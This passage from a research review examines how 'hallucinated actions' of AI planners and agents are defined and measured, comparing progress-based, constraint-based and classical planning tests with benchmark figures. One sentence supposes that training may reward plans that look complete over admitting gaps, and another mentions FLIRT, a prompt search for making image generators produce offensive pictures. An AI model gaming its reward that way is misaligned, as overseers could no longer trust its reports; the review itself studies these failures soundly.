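| | Question answering | Planning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The answer agrees with a database of facts | Each sub-task is feasible | The robot can perform the action |
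| Desirability | The tone is informative | The plan has the highest expected return | The actions complete the plan efficiently |
| Relevancy | The answer avoids unrelated topics | No added steps stray from the goal | Same as planning |
| Plausibility | The answer is well formed and believable | The plan is reasonable and seems to aim at the goal | Same as planning |

In this scheme, truth is one constraint among many, and nobody has to work out what an action claims. The tests for text could not handle the car's route against the traffic, but here it is a simple case. The developer lists the rules of the road as hard constraints, and the route breaks one. The scheme also includes the feasibility view, as the compliance entry for planning and control.

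Chakraborty and colleagues argue that deployed systems differ too much for one fixed test, and that developers can write their own because they know their system's constraints and costs. Writing such a test doesn't require a reference answer. The developer first collects possible failures from the hard limits of the setting (such as a region the robot must not enter), from the preferences of the people affected, and from trial runs of the model. The developer then assigns each failure to a characteristic, ignores any characteristic with no failures, and chooses how to measure the rest.

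Some planners already work this way. SayCanPay extends the robot system SayCan by estimating the payoff from following a plan, so that the robot avoids feasible plans that waste effort. Chakraborty and colleagues describe this as an improvement in desirability.

However, the definition covers much more than planning. A true answer in a sarcastic tone would be a hallucination if the developer wanted an informative tone. Chakraborty and colleagues also discuss FLIRT, a program that searches for prompts that make image generators produce offensive pictures, and they treat it as a test of how readily those generators hallucinate. A developer may well want to prevent both, but a model can be sarcastic or produce an offensive picture without being mistaken about anything.

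Another problem is that two developers' hallucination rates may measure entirely different things. A defender could answer that engineers call both cranes and lifts overloaded, although their limits differ. That is a fair reply for hard constraints, where every system has a definite limit, but it is weaker for desirability, where someone has to choose the limit.

### How far short is too far

For planning, the desirability entry requires the highest expected return. Let J*(s) be the best expected return from state s, and J(p) the expected return of plan p. Taken literally, the requirement means that a plan falls short whenever J(p) < J*(s). A van driver can make 20 deliveries in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and usually only a few of them give the shortest route. Every other order would be undesirable, and therefore hallucinated if it looked sensible. To avoid this, the developer has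 to choose a tolerance ε and count a plan as undesirable only when J(p) < J*(s) − ε. Jin and colleagues' test for agents that operate screens includes such a margin.

The tolerance can matter more than the model. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, gave agents 2,910 short tasks on web pages, such as filtering a table or moving a slider. A program checked whether the agent had completed each task. A person also performed every task twice, and the researchers kept the shorter attempt for comparison. They do not call inefficient runs hallucinations, but their results show what would happen if someone did. The figures below are for agents that saw only a screenshot and acted through screen coordinates:

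| Share of tasks that fail the standard (%) | Completed at all | Completed within twice the human steps | Completed within the human steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.6 | 22.2 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.2 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22.9 | 31.1 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.7 | 43.8 | 52.7 |

On the same runs, GPT-5.4's failure rate more than tripled from the most lenient standard to the strictest. It failed less often than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini when agents only had to complete the task, but considerably more often when they had to match the person's number of steps. That standard is harsh here because the median human attempt took only two steps, so one extra click is enough to fail.

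Whether an agent matches people can also depend on whether the developer counts steps or seconds. In another mode, Guan and colleagues numbered the clickable items on the screenshot, and the median run took as many steps as the person did. But even the fastest agent in the study, which used this mode, took 3.7 times as long as the person.

There is no reason to expect a strict standard to be easier to meet on longer tasks, and under such a standard working agents would normally count as hallucinating. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) provides hand-made optimal sequences for 369 computer tasks, and even the best of the 16 agents it covers needed significantly more steps than that. *UI-CUBE* (2025) reports that agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as humans on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones.

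Human attempts aren't a perfect measure of the best plan either. Guan and colleagues note that a task may not need as many steps as their recordings contain, and that an agent able to read a page's code might find a shorter way.

### What "plausible" could mean for a motor command

In text, the plausibility condition separates hallucinations from gibberish. It picks out errors a reader is likely to miss, and can do the same for a written plan that a person reviews. But a robot controller may output only seven numbers for the next position of the arm and gripper.

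The plausibility condition would exclude almost nothing if it required only that the command have the right format, with seven values in the permitted range, because nearly everything a trained controller produces would pass.

On a reading closer to the formal wording, the command must resemble normal ones. A critic trained on recorded movements could measure this, but the requirement would exclude some of the strangest failures. If the critic were trained only on good routes round the kitchen island in Soh and Lim's example, it might rate a path into the island as implausible. The collision would then not count as a hallucination, while a normal-looking grasp that missed by a centimetre would.

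Plausibility could also depend on whether an observer would find the movement sensible. People can judge a whole reach towards a cup this way, but they can hardly judge a single command that lasts a fraction of a second, and nobody reviews such commands before the robot executes them.

Chakraborty and colleagues' list of common measures does not settle the question. It has a row for planning, where the plausibility measures are called "preciseness" and "non-compliance rate", but none for control. Their definition requires plausibility, yet their procedure makes it optional, for use when people are concerned about being deceived. A developer of a robot controller could therefore drop the plausibility condition, but then calling a motor command hallucinated would only mean that it was bad.

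### A test of progress

A narrower definition does not include a tolerance. In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) study a language model that reads system logs and recommends how a security operator should respond to a cyberattack. The incident is over when the operator has contained the attack, assessed its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, protected the system against a repeat attack and restored services.

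Let T_t be the time remaining at stage t if all later actions are optimal. Action a_t is hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected value of this time:

E[T_{t+1} | a_0, …, a_t] ≥ E[T_t | a_0, …, a_{t−1}]

In their experiments, Hammar and colleagues measure time by the number of actions, not in hours. They give two examples of hallucinated actions. Patching a vulnerability that does not exist leaves the remaining time unchanged. Shutting down a component unrelated to the incident increases the remaining time, because someone has to undo the disruption.

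They describe hallucinations as outputs that seem plausible but are incorrect, yet their formal test doesn't require plausibility. A suggestion that doesn't help counts as a hallucination whether it is absurd or convincing.

An invented incident shows how the test works. Exactly one of two machines, a workstation and a server, is infected. The operator thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is the workstation and a 20 per cent chance that it is the server. Cleaning the workstation takes two actions and cleaning the server takes ten. As soon as the infected machine is clean, an alarm stops and the incident ends. The operator can also check the logs, which takes one action and shows which machine is infected.

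The best plan is to clean the workstation and move on to the server only if the alarm continues. It takes 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 actions on average. Checking the logs first would take 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.6. The expected time remaining at the start is therefore 4, and the possible first actions compare as follows:

| First action | Expected actions remaining afterwards | Reduction | Hallucinated? |
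|---|---|---|---|
| Begin cleaning the workstation | 3.0 | 1.0 | No |
| Check the logs | 3.6 | 0.4 | No |
| Begin cleaning the server | 3.8 | 0.2 | No |
| Patch a vulnerability that does not exist | 4.0 | 0 | Yes |
| Shut down an unrelated machine that must be restarted | 5.0 | −1.0 | Yes |

Checking the logs passes the test, although it is not the best first action. If the server is the infected machine, the check saves the operator from cleaning the workstation for nothing, which is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 actions on average. The check still passes if the logs point to the server and the operator then expects ten more actions instead of four, because the test averages over all the results the check could have had. This seems right, since the check only revealed that more actions were needed.

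Starting with the server is slow but useful. It completes one of ten actions that have a 20 per cent chance of being needed, and the operator can switch to the workstation straight afterwards. The patch is harmless but fails the test because it contributes nothing. Repeating a completed scan would fail for the same reason, so the test does not distinguish between the two, even though the patch rests on a false assumption about the system and the repeated scan may not.

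### How much waste the test allows

Hammar and colleagues' test turns out to be a test of suboptimality with a built-in tolerance. Let V be the expected number of actions remaining before an action, and V′ the number afterwards, with the best plan followed in both cases. The best action uses up one action and leaves V − 1. No other action can leave less, or V would not have been the minimum. The waste w caused by an action is therefore:

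w = 1 + V′ − V

An action is hallucinated if V′ ≥ V, that is, if w ≥ 1, which means it wastes the equivalent of at least one whole action. Checking the logs wastes only 0.6, but the useless patch wastes 1 and is therefore hallucinated. This largely answers the objection about tolerances, because the limit follows from the unit of counting, so the developer doesn't have to choose it separately.

But the result then depends on how much counts as one action. Hammar and colleagues allow an action to be any instruction that can be written as text. A model could recommend disconnecting the infected machine and patching the imaginary vulnerability as one action. The combination passes because it reduces the expected time, although half of it is useless. In their evaluation they therefore use a wider category, "ineffective", for actions that are either hallucinated or include unnecessary steps.

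The tolerance also disappears when nothing is uncertain. The number of remaining actions is then a whole number, so an action either reduces it by one, which makes the action optimal, or does not reduce it at all. Every suboptimal action is therefore hallucinated. Suppose a robot can reach a room in five moves clockwise round a corridor or seven moves anticlockwise. If it sets off anticlockwise, its first move raises the number remaining from five to six and is hallucinated. The other six moves pass, because from there carrying on is at least as good as turning back.

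If the developer measures time in hours, the test can give a different odd result because it leaves out the time the action takes. It compares only the work remaining before and after the action, so a ten-hour procedure that shortens the remaining work by one hour would pass.

Using expected time causes a problem when success is not certain. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the attacker has already destroyed the evidence that the operator must preserve. In that case the task can never be completed, so the expected time to complete it is infinite both before and after any action. Read literally, the definition then counts every action as hallucinated, even the most sensible. A practical version would need a time limit or a fixed penalty for failure.

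The verdict also depends on the goal. For one incident involving ransomware, which locks up a victim's files, Hammar and colleagues' recommended plan copies the infected server's entire disk before wiping it. This counts as progress because the goal includes preserving evidence. If the goal were only to restore services, the copy would be as useless as the patch and would count as hallucinated under this test. Whoever defines the goal therefore influences this test, much as whoever sets the cost function influences the flexible definition.

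### Why nobody can apply the test exactly

To calculate the remaining time, an evaluator has to know the best way to continue. The definition makes sense only if this is the best way for an operator who has to learn from observations. If the later actions came from someone who already knew which machine was infected, the expected time would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 actions both before and after the log check, so the check would count as hallucinated, as would every other attempt to gather information.

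Finding that continuation requires the probabilities, the effects of every action and a solution to the whole planning problem. Someone who had all of this would have little need for the model's recommendations. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) write that the exact calculation is not feasible in practice because it requires knowledge of the attacker's behaviour. They add that asking an operator to assess every action would defeat the purpose of the system.

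That earlier paper defined hallucinated actions differently. It measured the expected time remaining if the model itself chose all later actions, and counted an action as hallucinated only if that time stayed exactly the same. Shutting down an unrelated machine would not have counted, because it makes the time longer. The newer definition also includes actions that increase the time.

The change to optimal continuation matters just as much. Under the earlier definition, the same action could be hallucinated for one model and not for another. If a model would clean the workstation first whatever the logs showed, checking the logs would not shorten its recovery, so the check would be hallucinated. For a model that acted on the result, the check would count as progress. Assuming optimal continuation removes this dependence on the model's later mistakes, but the resulting quantity is usually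 unknown, whereas the earlier one could be estimated by running the model.

In practice, Hammar and colleagues have the model predict the remaining time for several candidate actions and reject the candidates if the predictions differ too much. To set that limit, they needed examples of hallucinated actions, which they identified by hand. They also wrote the correct response plans, using records of each attack. The definition needs no reference answer in principle, but in the experiments people supplied something close to one.

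The published rates are also hard to interpret. In the 2025 paper, a table lists the percentage of ineffective actions as 8.40 for Hammar and colleagues' system and 11.12 for Gemini 2.5, the best of three general-purpose models. Recovery took an average of 13.46 and 16.21 actions respectively. In all 20 rows of the table, the ineffective figure is about five less than the recovery time. One would expect that gap if the figures were counts of wasted actions in incidents that need about five useful ones, but it would be a strange coincidence if they were percentages. If they are counts, well over half of the actions were ineffective for both systems. The scoring also adds two to the recovery time, instead of one, for an action with unnecessary steps, so the recovery times mix a lack of progress with inefficiency.

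### Four faults that need separate tests

These definitions run together four faults that call for different tests:

- **Breaking a hard constraint.** A checker needs only the rule and enough facts to apply it.
- **Meeting a soft preference poorly.** A checker needs a cost function and a limit on the cost.
- **Making no progress.** A checker needs the goal and the action's effects on it, including what the agent could learn.
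- **Being suboptimal.** A checker needs a cost function and the best available alternative.

An action can have one of these faults without the others. Wiping an infected server immediately may be the fastest way to restore services, but it breaks the rules of a company that requires a copy of the disk first. If every way of stopping an attack takes a website offline for an hour, even the best response exceeds a 30-minute limit on downtime. A developer who set that limit would call the response hallucinated, while one who compared it with the alternatives would not. Chakraborty and colleagues describe desirability both as meeting soft constraints and, for planning, as maximising return, so it allows either reading. Soh and Lim's definition of plan hallucination adds another standard, since it includes any failure to reach the goal.

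An optimal strategy can include a useless action. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) discusses this for Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choices with uncertain results. If a useless action carries no penalty and comes after the agent has collected every reward, it does not lower the total. The paper adds an option to do nothing and a criterion that rules out such actions.

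Researchers in classical planning test for useless steps separately from suboptimality. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) explains that part of a plan is redundant if the plan still works without it, and that a plan with no redundant parts is "perfectly justified". The robot's seven-move trip is perfectly justified, because the robot would not arrive if it skipped any of the moves, but the trip is still longer than necessary. This test doesn't require knowing the best plan, but it does require a complete plan and the effects of its actions, so it is of little help to an agent that decides one step at a time.

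Deciding whether a plan is perfectly justified is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for all large plans. More limited checks are easier. *ACPBench* (2024), a set of questions about planning, includes questions about whether a plan would still work without one action or two consecutive ones, which a program can determine quickly. Checking pairs matters when, for example, a plan opens a window and immediately closes it again, and the goal requires a closed window. Removing either action alone would break the plan, but removing both would not. Under Hammar and colleagues' test, opening the window is hallucinated because it increases the remaining work, while closing it is progress.

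*LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines redundant actions for agents that choose each step as they go. An action is redundant if, given what the agent has already observed, it neither advances an unfinished part of the task nor resolves an uncertainty that matters to the task. Searching an unopened drawer for a laptop is therefore not redundant, even if the drawer is empty, but searching it again is. Applying this test doesn't require a complete plan or a best continuation. Someone still has to judge which uncertainties matter, but that is much easier than solving the whole task.

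Ding and colleagues applied the test to their own agent, also called LAMB, and to PABU, an agent that keeps a written summary of its progress. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, 16.4 per cent of LAMB's actions and 34.1 per cent of PABU's were redundant. Repeats of recently failed actions made up 20.06 per cent of all PABU's actions and none of LAMB's. Ding and colleagues suggest that written summaries usually record that the agent tried something but often leave out whether or why it failed. If so, these useless actions come from lost information, and Zhang and colleagues' test for ignoring the interaction history might also detect them.

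An agent can take fewer redundant actions and still complete fewer tasks. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, 4.66 per cent of PABU's actions were redundant, compared with 9.45 per cent of LAMB's, but PABU completed 61.5 per cent of the tasks and LAMB 83.5 per cent. Ding and colleagues explain that PABU stopped early on complex tasks, where redundant actions usually build up. A hallucination rate based on progress alone would favour PABU because it stopped early.

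Such a rate could also miss agents that pursue the wrong goal. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, found two recurring forms of failure. In a progress stall, the agent loops or repeats ineffective actions. In silent semantic drift, the agent has departed from the user's goal but keeps taking actions that look reasonable individually. A program can detect many stalls by looking for repetition, but a drifting agent keeps doing new things, so the program has to compare them with what the user wanted.

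Knowing that an agent has stalled does little to identify the cause. Guan and colleagues found that 55.8 per cent of 8,864 failed runs ended in a loop of repeated actions. The loops occurred at broadly similar rates across every type of underlying failure, so the researchers treat looping as a symptom. An agent that keeps dragging a slider past the required value is making no progress, but it has understood the instruction, found the right slider and broken no rule.

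## The view that these are ordinary planning errors

Researchers in automated planning already have names for most of these faults. They would say the agent dragging the slider is following a plan that does not reach its goal. On this view, the older terms are better than "hallucination" because they are exact, a program can apply them, and they describe what went wrong without requiring a guess about what the agent believed.

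### Applicable, executable, valid and optimal

Planning researchers usually describe a task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which lists the objects, the starting state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of each action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give the standard terms. They write γ(s, a) for the state that results from action a in state s:

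- An action is **applicable** in s if γ(s, a) exists, which requires all its preconditions to hold in s.
- A plan is **executable** if each action is applicable in the state that the earlier actions produce.
- A plan is **valid** if it is executable and its final state satisfies the goal.
- A valid plan is **optimal** if no other valid plan is shorter (or cheaper, where actions differ in cost).

A program called VAL checks the first three properties. Howey, Long and Fox built it for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004).

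Suppose the robot with the shirt has one hand, and someone has already opened the cupboard. The goal is for the basin to be full and the soap to be in the robot's hand. A model proposes three steps:

| Step | Preconditions | State before the step | Applicable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the bucket | Hand empty | Hand empty | Yes |
| Pour the water into the basin | Holding the full bucket | Holding the full bucket | Yes |
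| Take the soap | Hand empty, cupboard open | Holding the bucket, cupboard open | No |

VAL would reject this plan at the third step and report that the hand must be empty. Howey and colleagues added such advice because a bare rejection can be hard to interpret. In their example, a factory machine has a complicated list of starting conditions, and a plan fails only because nobody has switched the machine on. The advice gives the unmet condition but not the action that would achieve it, since finding that action can be as hard as planning from scratch. Here the obvious repair is for the robot to put the bucket down before taking the soap, which makes the plan valid and, at four steps, optimal.

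The same terms cover other variations. A plan that ends when the robot puts the bucket down is executable but invalid. A plan in which the robot takes the soap, returns it and takes it again is valid but not optimal. VAL can't show that a plan is optimal by checking that plan alone, because doing so requires a search for shorter ones.

These categories overlap heavily with the proposed definitions of hallucination. Lin and colleagues define reasoning hallucinations as "seemingly plausible plans which are in fact logically flawed or unsupported", and this definition would include the three-step soap plan. Calling that plan a hallucination adds only the suggestion that the model represented the robot's hand as empty, and nothing in the plan establishes this.

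The older scheme also covers invented objects. If a plan names a washing machine that the task does not contain, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues class the plan as malformed. When an agent acts one step at a time, their simulator returns an error message for an unknown name and lets the agent continue, but it ends the run as a safety violation if an action is inapplicable. They reason that a system can reject an unknown name harmlessly, whereas an inapplicable action might be dangerous. In their scheme, naming an object that does not exist, the most familiar example of a hallucinated action, is therefore a milder fault than an inapplicable action such as reaching for the soap with a full hand.

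### Language models' plans under a validator

*PlanBench* (2022) is a set of planning tests for language models. Many of its problems come from Blocksworld, in which a hand stacks blocks into towers. GPT-4 failed most of the Blocksworld tests, and in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati called progress "surprisingly slow". OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 23.63 per cent of a set of longer Blocksworld problems, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024).

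Those results no longer describe the best models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since updated, generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains and checked every plan with VAL. Their Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, against at most five in PlanBench. They also replaced every name with a random string, which leaves the problem itself unchanged:

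| Tasks solved (of 360) | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini does not lead in every domain. In Rovers, a domain about exploration vehicles, it solved 16 of 45 tasks, while the conventional planner Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Scorpion Maidu also needed one processor core and at most half an hour per task, while the language models used far more computing power.

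Other planning tasks remain hard for newer models. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the household-plan study, tested models on pictures of railway puzzles. Each model had to add all its track at once, and a simulator then moved every car. On 200 hard puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30.5 per cent at the first attempt and 59.5 per cent within five attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved 39.5 per cent within five, and none of the other seven models exceeded 10 per cent.

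Validators also show how plans fail. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested four older models, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, on 50 tasks. When the models had to write complete plans for the solvable tasks, 89 per cent of the failed plans contained an inapplicable action. Only 1.3 per cent of all plans were malformed, a category that includes plans with invented objects. As in the SIMMER kitchen tests, counting only invented names as hallucinations would have missed most of the failures.

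Unsolvable tasks need a different check, because VAL can reject a particular plan but cannot show that no plan exists. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made ten of their tasks unsolvable, for instance by removing the only lorry in a destination city. The models recognised that these tasks were unsolvable in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9 per cent). They made the opposite error, declaring a solvable task impossible, in only one of 1,440 attempts.

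Results for somewhat newer models come from Sun and colleagues, who used a model as judge because their tasks have no formal description. Besides removing tools, they made tasks impossible in three other ways:

| Impossible tasks refused (%) | Contradictory constraints | Missing information | Missing image or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 53 |

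Gemini 3 Pro refused four times as often when the constraints contradicted each other as when it lacked the image it needed. A single rate for "recognising impossible tasks" would hide most of this variation.

### Objections to the word itself

Critics also object that "hallucination" is misleading, even for text. Ji and colleagues note that in psychology the word refers to a perception. A model that plans from a written description perceives nothing in the ordinary sense. In a 2023 essay, *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate*, the researcher Beren Millidge proposed "confabulation" instead, which in people means filling gaps in memory with invented material without intending to deceive. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* applies the term to planning, describing models as "confidently confabulating nonsensical answers" to unsolvable problems.

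The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater make a different objection in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They argue that a language model is indifferent to the truth rather than misperceiving it.

The objection about perception is weaker for agents that use cameras or screenshots. An agent that reads "Cancel" as "Submit" has made something like a perceptual mistake. "Confabulation" would better suit the agent that made up how long an inspection would last. But "hallucination" and "confabulation" both imply a cause, so switching terms would not satisfy someone who wants to report only that a precondition failed.

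Researchers do use the word "hallucination" inconsistently. *AI Hallucinations* reports a search for definitions in several databases. The search terms matched 483 records in Scopus and 885 in PLOS journals. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), that review covered fourteen databases and found no consistent usage. The same paper describes a 2024 audit of 103 publications on language processing, with a survey of 171 practitioners. The audit also found shifting definitions, and a gap between how researchers define the term and how users experience the problem.

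Liu and colleagues accept that "hallucination" has too many definitions but think the word is too established to replace. Their rule that each evaluation must specify its reference world would make results easier to compare, but it does not show that planning research needs the word.

### What "error" leaves out

The main reply to the planning researchers is that "error" leaves out why an action failed, which "hallucination" is meant to explain. VAL reports that the robot's hand was full when it reached for the soap. The model may have wrongly represented the bucket as already put down. It may have represented the bucket correctly but failed to use that information when choosing the next step. Or training may have taught it to produce plans that look complete, because they scored better than admitting that something was missing. VAL's report would be the same in all three cases, but the first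 calls for better observation, the second for better search and the third for better incentives.

This reply is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' claim that hallucinated actions are a subset of wrong actions, because they define the subset by its cause. Liu and colleagues classify remedies by what they change. Retrieved documents and fuller descriptions of the environment change what information the model has. Outside checks and training to abstain change how it judges claims or the reward it receives for making them. Other training improves its internal representation of the world.

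Two experiments support the premise that similar failures can have different causes. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks with more and more of the names replaced by meaningless ones. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 to 40.0 per cent. The additional failures were malformed and inapplicable actions, which a validator might also report for a model that searches badly. But the problems and their shortest solutions had not changed, so the cause was the vocabulary.

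In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari and Prencipe (2026) studied agents that asked a clarifying question when the request was already clear. In their small artificial environment, this visible failure had two internal signatures that "call for different fixes". A probe, which reads information from a model's internal activity, could tell the two apart in their sample.

Neither experiment shows that "hallucinated" is the right dividing line. The link to better observation is doubtful even in Liu and colleagues' own example of the missing Submit button, because the agent could already read the page's code and showing it more of the page might not have helped.

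### Whether the label predicts the remedy

The separate word "hallucination" would be justified if failures with that label responded to different fixes from other failures. A researcher could test this on failures that a validator puts in the same class, such as inapplicable actions. If the failures came from different classes, the label might predict which fix works only because it repeats the validator's distinction between an unknown name and an unmet precondition.

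The researcher would then label each failure before trying any fix, perhaps by asking the model whether the robot's hand is empty, much as Liu and colleagues question models in HalluWorld. Each run would restart from just before the failure under three conditions: unchanged, with better observation, and with better search. Let g be the gain in success from a fix, compared with the unchanged runs. With H for hallucinated failures and O for others, the quantity of interest is:

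D = [g(H, observation) − g(O, observation)] − [g(H, search) − g(O, search)]

Suppose better observation raises success by 50 percentage points for hallucinated failures and 10 for others, while better search raises it by 15 and 40. Then D = (50 − 10) − (15 − 40) = 65, and the label helps a developer choose between the fixes. If the gains were instead 50 and 30 from observation, and 40 and 20 from search, D would be zero. Hallucinated failures would be easier to repair with either fix, but the label wouldn't help a developer choose between them, because observation would be better by 10 points for both groups.

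Published experiments cover parts of this test, but none of those described here labels individual failures as hallucinated or not and then compares competing fixes on both groups.

Li, Lin and colleagues come close to testing whether better observation would help. GPT-6.1 Terra copied 97.2 per cent of 180 railway boards exactly, yet only 22.8 per cent of its first layouts worked. Replacing the picture with an exact written description raised this to 24.3 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers gave the model a working layout as text, it correctly predicted all four requested future states in 91.3 per cent of cases. Most of its failures therefore look like planning errors, not misreadings of the board. But the researchers measured the average effect across all the puzzles, so the written description could still have helped with a small group of misread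 boards.

Their results also show why a test should measure whether the whole plan works. After a failure, the model saw pictures of what had gone wrong and submitted a new layout. The revision removed the reported fault in 175 of 417 cases, but 132 of those 175 layouts failed somewhere else, and only 43 solved the puzzle.

In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' step-by-step tests, agents could check the current state but did so before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, and most failed runs ended with an inapplicable action. More checking might not fix this, because the same models did better when they wrote a whole plan in advance and could check nothing. The best result was 77.5 per cent with whole plans and 40.0 per cent step by step. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the step-by-step agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan.

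*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) provides some evidence on better search as a remedy. In its system, language models translate a task into PDDL for a conventional planner. GPT-5.4 did much better with this help than on its own, solving every problem in three of four PlanBench datasets. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 per cent with or without it. How much a remedy helps can therefore depend on the model as much as on the type of failure.

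Naming types of error can help a model correct its plans. Sun and colleagues had a critic comment on a model's plans before the model revised them. For complete plans by InternVL3.5-241B, an open model, this raised the share of correct plans from 22.0 to 42.7 per cent. When the critic also had a list of six error types, the share rose to 60.0 per cent. For decisions about only the next few steps, the list made almost no difference. Hallucination was one of the six types, but the comparison tested the list as a whole, so the benefit may have come from the other five.

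*Sentry* (2026), a system that intervenes when an agent fails, provides a good model for the unchanged condition. Its developers resumed runs from 200 saved points where an agent had gone wrong, each with and without a repair message. The agent recovered from the immediate failure in 60.5 per cent of cases with the message and 33.5 per cent without it. Without the unaided runs, the developers would have credited the message with many recoveries that needed no help.

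In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) make the broadest version of the claim that an error's label predicts its remedy. Drawing on about 60 published results, they argue that each fix mainly removes its own group of errors and leaves the others. However, they find that one fix often covers several labels. For example, letting a model run Python code helps with arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and dates. Their evidence comes from separate studies, many of them about text or code, rather than from trying several fixes on the same failures. The evidence also suggests that developers may need fewer categories than researchers have named.

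## The same six actions judged by each definition

The choice of definition matters here because the definitions of a hallucinated action agree on only one of the six actions proposed for the robot with the dirty shirt. The room has a basin and tap, a full bucket, a shower that a house rule forbids, and soap in a closed cupboard. The robot knows all of this, but it doesn't know that the water to the tap is off.

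The first five verdict columns follow, in order, the definitions by Soh and Lim, Liu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Chakraborty and colleagues (the "flexible" definition), and Hammar and colleagues. The last column gives the term planning researchers would use instead. The feasibility column covers only physical limits, and the flexible column assumes the developer has made the house rule a hard constraint.

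| Proposed action | Cannot be carried out | Assumes something false | Conflicts with the context | Flexible definition | Makes no progress | Planning term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Open the washing machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Malformed |
| (B) Take the soap from the closed cupboard | Yes | Depends | No | Yes | Yes | Inapplicable |
| (C) Wash the shirt in the shower | No | No | Yes | Yes | Depends | Breaks a constraint |
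| (D) Fill the basin from the tap | Yes | Depends | No | Yes | Yes | Inapplicable |
| (E) Carry the bucket away and back | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not optimal |
| (F) Report that nothing can be done | No | Only as a statement | Only as a statement | Depends | Yes | Solvable task declared unsolvable |

Opening the washing machine counts as a hallucinated action under every definition. The robot cannot do it, the command names an object that isn't there, the robot could see that the object is missing, and trying doesn't help get the shirt clean. Researchers often introduce hallucinated actions with cases like this, such as a click on a missing button, which makes their definitions look more alike than they are.

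The verdicts on the other five actions depend on four questions:

- Does the evaluator compare the action with the world, or with the agent's view of it?
- Does the fault lie in what the agent believed, or in what the action achieves?
- Do only physical limits count, or also rules that people set?
- Does the verdict apply to a single action, or to the whole plan?

### The world or the agent's view

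The tap example can be judged differently against the actual world than against the robot's view of it, because the water is off but nothing the robot has seen or read shows this. Liu and colleagues' verdict also depends on which claims the evaluator reads into the command.

Even whether an action is judged feasible depends on how someone describes it. The robot cannot "fill the basin" but can "turn the handle of the tap", although its arm would move the same way in both cases.

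The progress test gives a "yes" because the robot can wash the shirt in the full bucket, so filling the basin would be a wasted step even if the tap worked. Suppose instead that the robot had to fill the basin, could do so from the bucket in two actions (lift and pour), and estimated a 90 per cent chance that the tap worked. Trying the tap first would take 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2 actions on average. The attempt would lower the expected number of remaining actions from 1.2 to 0.2, so it would count as progress. An evaluator who knew that the water was off would calculate two remaining actions both before and after the attempt, and would call it hallucinated. Anyone applying the test therefore has to decide whose information to use for the expected value.

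### Belief or outcome

The feasibility view counts taking the soap from the closed cupboard as a hallucinated action because it is impossible. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the action is wrong but not hallucinated, because the plan only leaves out a step, as in their example of an agent that tries to walk before standing up.

That "no" is somewhat uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues also count actions that "disregard" what the agent has observed, and the robot has seen that the cupboard is closed. Their example suggests that they mean only some failures to use an observation. If the robot had misread the door as open, they would call the action hallucinated, so applying their definition requires evidence that isn't in the written plan.

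### Physical limits or human rules

Washing the shirt in the shower is possible and works, but the rule forbids it, so Zhang and colleagues count it as a hallucination and Liu and colleagues do not. If nobody had told the robot about the rule, Zhang and colleagues would not count it as a hallucination either. It would still be one under the flexible definition, because the developer's list of constraints applies whether or not the robot has seen the list.

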